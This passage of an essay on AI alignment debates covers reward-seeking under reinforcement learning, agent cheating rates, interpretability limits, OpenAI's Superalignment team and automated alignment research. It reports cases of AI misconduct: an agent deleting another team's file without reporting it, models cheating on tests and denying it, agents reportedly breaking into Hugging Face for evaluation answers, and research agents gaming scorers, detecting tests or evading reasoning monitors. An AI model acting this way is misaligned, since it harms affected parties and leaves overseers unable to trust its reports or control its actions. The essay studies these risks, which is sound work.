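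*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this in a small simulation. A trait that was absent from the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative. If no answer showed the trait, training couldn't increase it. That last result gives some support to Ishan's blank start, but a network trained on internet text isn't blank when reinforcement learning begins, because it has already learned about lying and cheating as well as kindness.

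Varied training may favour a more worrying trait, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants. Doing so helps on every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only with that test. *Physics of RL* used a toy model to argue that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues likewise predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

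This comes closest to a measured version of Shapira's slide. Companies want general agents, so they train on varied tasks, which could unintentionally favour a general habit of pursuing reward. But a model that tries to please its grader is still far from one that seizes resources and makes successors.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed its grader more as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. So RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seekers, at least not in the amounts used for Olmo.

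Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar traits in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour much more broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main result on a small open model from OpenAI. After 100 training steps, the model behaved better in areas it hadn't trained on and was harder to talk into playing a bad character. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

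This counts against the idea that training by results must make a model ruthless. The traits that spread depend on what is rewarded, and developers have some control over that. However, they can reward honesty only where they can recognise it, so Shapira's objection to human feedback still applies to work that nobody can check.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of current agents. It includes a test of how often twenty models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

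OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models fell in between, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

All of these companies begin by training a model to imitate human text, yet the worst result is nearly eighty times the best. Imitation evidently isn't enough to produce good behaviour, and what developers do afterwards makes a very large difference. This is a problem for the claim that models behave well "by default", but less of one for the hope that companies can train them to behave. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated the least, so cheating doesn't simply rise with ability. Byrnes had already said that companies had learned since o3 to limit the damage from RLVR, and he expects their methods to stop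 working only when training relies on RLVR far more heavily.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate is high for a system that must never fail badly. If each run were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs. Most of those cases would be minor, and a company could correct them. Shapira worries about a system whose first serious failure can't be corrected, and an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence about the risk of such a failure. A low score may also be partly due to models behaving better when they suspect a test.

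Other tests in 2026 were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In July, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This is much closer to the coffee-fetching disaster Shapira had stopped expecting than anything he saw in Claude Code, because the agents broke into another company's systems to complete a limited task.

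## Could inspecting models, or having AI do the research, solve the problem?

If good behaviour is weak evidence about a stronger model, developers could try to look inside it. At LessOnline in June 2026, Shapira argued that they barely do. He said they mostly rely on black-box tests, which judge a model by its outputs alone, then take a quick look inside and release the model if they see no red flags.

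Shapira illustrates this danger with a student who gets an A by noticing that some answers are logically inconsistent and seeing others reflected in a mirror. He expects a superintelligence to pass its safety tests in much the same way, then do something else once it is free.

A model can fake good behaviour for a test only if it can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), recorded more signs that the model could do this. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Detecting a test doesn't prove deception, since a model may do so and behave no differently, but it makes the model's very low cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison harder to interpret.

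### Readable records

An audience member named Slava thought the black-box picture was out of date. He said much of the past year's progress had come from the software around the models, and that companies were moving towards teams of agents. People could read the agents' messages to each other, he said, and so could weaker agents that were less capable of doing harm. He expected superintelligence to look like a company, with managers and clear responsibilities.

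Shapira conceded that a large organisation of agents would be open to inspection by default, but he was more worried about an AI that escapes from one. Computer viruses have often done more damage than their creators intended, and he thinks a well-meaning company could make the same mistake. An aligned system might find a way to replicate, then build a successor that lacks some of the original safeguards. A program trying to spread would have good reason to make itself hard to inspect.

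This explains why inspection would fail after an escape, but Slava wanted to catch the system before it escaped. The decision to replicate would probably leave some trace in the agents' messages or reasoning. Shapira could have argued that such records may be misleading, as a model's written thoughts became after Google accidentally penalised them.

### Intellidynamics

Shapira told Kevin Zhu, founder of the research training programme Algoverse, that much of AI safety research was "kinda fake", because he expects studies of today's model personalities to stop mattering. Algoverse had done this kind of research. Other researchers had found that training a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Algoverse found that bad examples in a prompt could have a similar effect without further training.

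Shapira wants more work on what he calls intellidynamics, the study of what to expect from any highly intelligent system, whatever its personality or internal workings. By highly intelligent, he means that the system can take a description of a goal, plan a way to reach it, and get there using few resources and before other agents. He gave the example of MIRI's research on decision theory and on how an ideal agent would handle uncertainty about logic.

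In an interview with Shapira for *The Most Likely AI Doom Scenario* (2025), Jim Babcock, a developer of the forum LessWrong, described the sort of result this approach produces. If someone asks which of all possible strategies would make the most money, the literal answer is to turn the Earth into a computer that stores an enormous number as that person's bank balance. The trouble comes from choosing whichever strategy gives the largest number, and no part of the system has to be malicious for this to happen.

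Intellidynamics can describe what an extreme goal-seeker would do, but it can't establish that developers will build one, and Pope disputed that they will. Emergent misalignment is evidence about how training changes a model's aims, so it is more relevant to that dispute than Shapira allows. Shapira also told Zhu that studying personalities seemed almost inconsistent with a high P(doom), because an AI whose personality people can adjust must still be fairly transparent to them. Zhu, whose P(doom) was 25% to 60%, answered that researchers can't yet do this work on smarter systems. Many of their methods work only at a small scale, and extending them will take time.

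### What interpretability can find

Zhu also defended interpretability, though he accepted that some findings from toy models won't carry over. Shapira asked him to imagine the chess champion Magnus Carlsen explaining a move, and suggested that Carlsen might have little to offer beyond having seen a lot of chess. Zhu replied that another grandmaster would understand him, and that a long enough explanation could eventually make sense to a beginner. Shapira then described two AI strategists who each write a ten-page plan for a presidential candidate. Both plans look sensible, but one strategist wins twice as often, and explaining why might take a million pages.

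Zhu's counterexample was Strassen's algorithm for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications for a pair of two-by-two grids, and Strassen's needs seven. When a program applies Strassen's method repeatedly, a pair of 1,024-by-1,024 grids takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The seven products look almost random to someone who doesn't know the theory behind them, and Zhu's point was that an explanation can exist even when it is hard to find.

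But nobody can verify a campaign plan by working through the algebra, as anyone can with Strassen's algorithm. Shapira's example is closer to the advice that people would want from a superintelligence. Still, a safety researcher would only need to know whether the system that wrote the plan is trying to deceive its readers, which might be much easier to find out than why the plan will win.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks that his field offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. A model can spread one concept across many neurons, and the tools for finding such concepts often miss things. Researchers may find evidence of deception in a model, but showing that a model isn't deceptive is far harder. They would have to be confident that the part they didn't understand contained nothing important, and Nanda doesn't know whether understanding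 99% of a model would be enough. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools miss them.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes, which are simple detectors for particular patterns inside a model, take little compute and can pass suspicious cases to slower checks. Researchers might also be able to alter a model's internal state so that it no longer detects that it is being tested. If this worked reliably, it would be a good answer to the problem of the cheating student. For superintelligence, Nanda sees three options: not building it, deploying it without fully reliable safeguards, or having less powerful AI find better methods first.

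### Superalignment

OpenAI already planned to have AI find the methods when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised them a fifth of its computing power and set a target of four years.

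Shapira responded that month with an article in The Information, a technology news site, headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". He explained superalignment as preventing superintelligent computers from wreaking havoc, and quoted one team member's blunter name for it, "notkilleveryoneism". In 2026 he told Zhu that it was "stunning and impressive" for OpenAI to admit publicly that it didn't know how to scale its alignment methods to superintelligence.

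The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Shapira discussed the resignations with the journalist Robert Wright the next day, in an interview he later released as *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* (2025). He saw them as part of a pattern that included Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic; Paul Christiano, who had left to found an alignment research centre; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned more recently. Shapira gave their P(doom)s as 10 to 25%, 50% and 70% respectively. He thought OpenAI's experts kept leaving because they could see that the company wasn't on track to solve the problem.

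Wright suggested that people with such high P(doom)s would never be satisfied with any major AI company, and Shapira said that was fair. The departures are also weak evidence about whether the research could succeed, because a team without enough support can fail even if its plan is sound. Later that week, Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had taken a back seat to products.

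### A fifty-year problem

Shapira told Wright that learning to control a superintelligence might take fifty years. He compared it with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer seems obviously to be no, since checking a proof looks much easier than finding one, but nobody had proved it since 1971. If a precisely stated question can go unsolved for that long, Shapira argued, companies are fooling themselves when they race to build products and work on alignment on the side.

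Wright objected that P versus NP belongs to pure mathematics, whereas alignment is partly a social problem. Shapira replied that alignment is both mathematical and social. One mathematical problem, he said, is working out what would keep an AI's original aims stable if it writes the code for its successor, which may then write another.

The comparison with P versus NP looks different now that AI does advanced mathematics. The problem was still open in early December 2026, but if AI can do much of the work, fifty years' worth of human research need not take fifty years. Superalignment rested on the same hope. But nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe the way a computer can verify a formal proof, line by line.

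### Can an AI control its successor?

Shapira thinks a human-level AI will lose control of whatever it builds next. He told Babcock that chatbots would probably soon discuss moral trade-offs as well as the best human, and that he was surprised they had come so close. But to do something very ambitious, such an AI would need to train a more goal-driven system. Shapira expects that system to cheat on both the AI's tests and ours.

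Babcock agreed, and described an overseer who has to approve a new medicine made in 730 chemical steps. An overseer who doesn't know enough chemistry can't tell whether the steps produce a medicine or something dangerous, and an AI overseer could have the same problem. He also worried that two AIs might agree to approve everything and share the gains. Even if supervision worked, it would be slow and expensive, so a company that skipped it would have an advantage.

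Developers can also set traps by giving a model fake chances to cheat and penalising it in training when it takes them. Babcock thought this would probably help a little for a while. A smarter model would recognise the fake chances, behave well around them and take the real ones.

Even so, he put the chance of doom at only about 50%. One of his hopes is that an AI will become a good alignment researcher before it is goal-driven enough to try to take over. Another is that an AI just short of superintelligence will realise that the next generation poses the same danger to it as to humanity, and call for a pause.

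Babcock's hope depends on a period in which AI is good enough to help with research but still weak enough to manage. Shapira has reason to take it seriously, because that period has already lasted longer than he once expected. In his introduction to the interview, he wrote that in 2007 he would have expected less than a year between an AI passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and runaway self-improvement. He admitted that this would have been wrong.

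### What automated researchers have done

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the deadline it gave Superalignment, and hopes this researcher will also work on alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

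Anthropic has published measured results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether Claude could find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

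For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with ideal training, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

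The students ended up much better than their teacher, which supports Pope's view that a simple overseer can guide a more capable learner. But Claude could send each idea to a server that scored it using the correct answers, and nobody will have those answers for questions that only a superintelligence can solve. The best method also worked less well on other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and it made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system.

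Some copies of Claude tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the student to ignore the teacher and pick that answer. Anthropic caught these attempts and disqualified them.

In August, Anthropic reported a broader test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failings, including deception and flattery. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failing. On deception in a small Google model, it closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

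The same project included a small test of Shapira's claim about successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had tried more than fifty approaches and closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. Sonnet's best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

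A weaker model can therefore improve the alignment of a stronger one, at least on benchmarks. This supports the hopeful view, but both models belong to the same generation of technology, and Sonnet didn't have to outwit a system that was trying to resist it. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Byrnes expects to erode good character.

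*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical report on this work, explains that its researchers chose failings that public benchmarks already measure. It contrasts these with problems where people can't easily judge success, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Even on measurable problems, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The monitor relied partly on Claude's reasoning, which tended to reveal such attempts, and the reasoning of future models may not.

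### Mistakes that nobody catches

AI systems that do alignment research could lead a company to trust a dangerous model even if they never try to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) in which each generation of AI helps people estimate whether the next one is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated risk is low, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

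One reason is that combining evidence is difficult. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five miss it. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the total chance is about 5,000 times higher. Copies of one AI share their training and parameters, so they may well make the same mistakes.

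Human scientists share false assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get a safe chance to correct their mistakes, because a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

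An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, it might write a test for scheming and save it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested would learn from the filename that it was in a test, so the AI that wrote the test would have helped it cheat without intending to.

This is a more careful argument than Shapira's, because it applies even if the AIs doing the research aren't pursuing goals of their own. It also allows for a solution. Developers could train AI on research people can check and try to predict whether the skill will carry over to research they can't check. They could also break difficult judgements into easier ones, though nobody has a good way to do this when the evidence is correlated. Anthropic hopes that better methods for weak teachers will eventually help train AI to judge research that people find hard to grade. For that purpose,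 the failure on Sonnet 4 matters more than the score of 0.97, because the method would have to work on models and tasks for which nobody has the answers.
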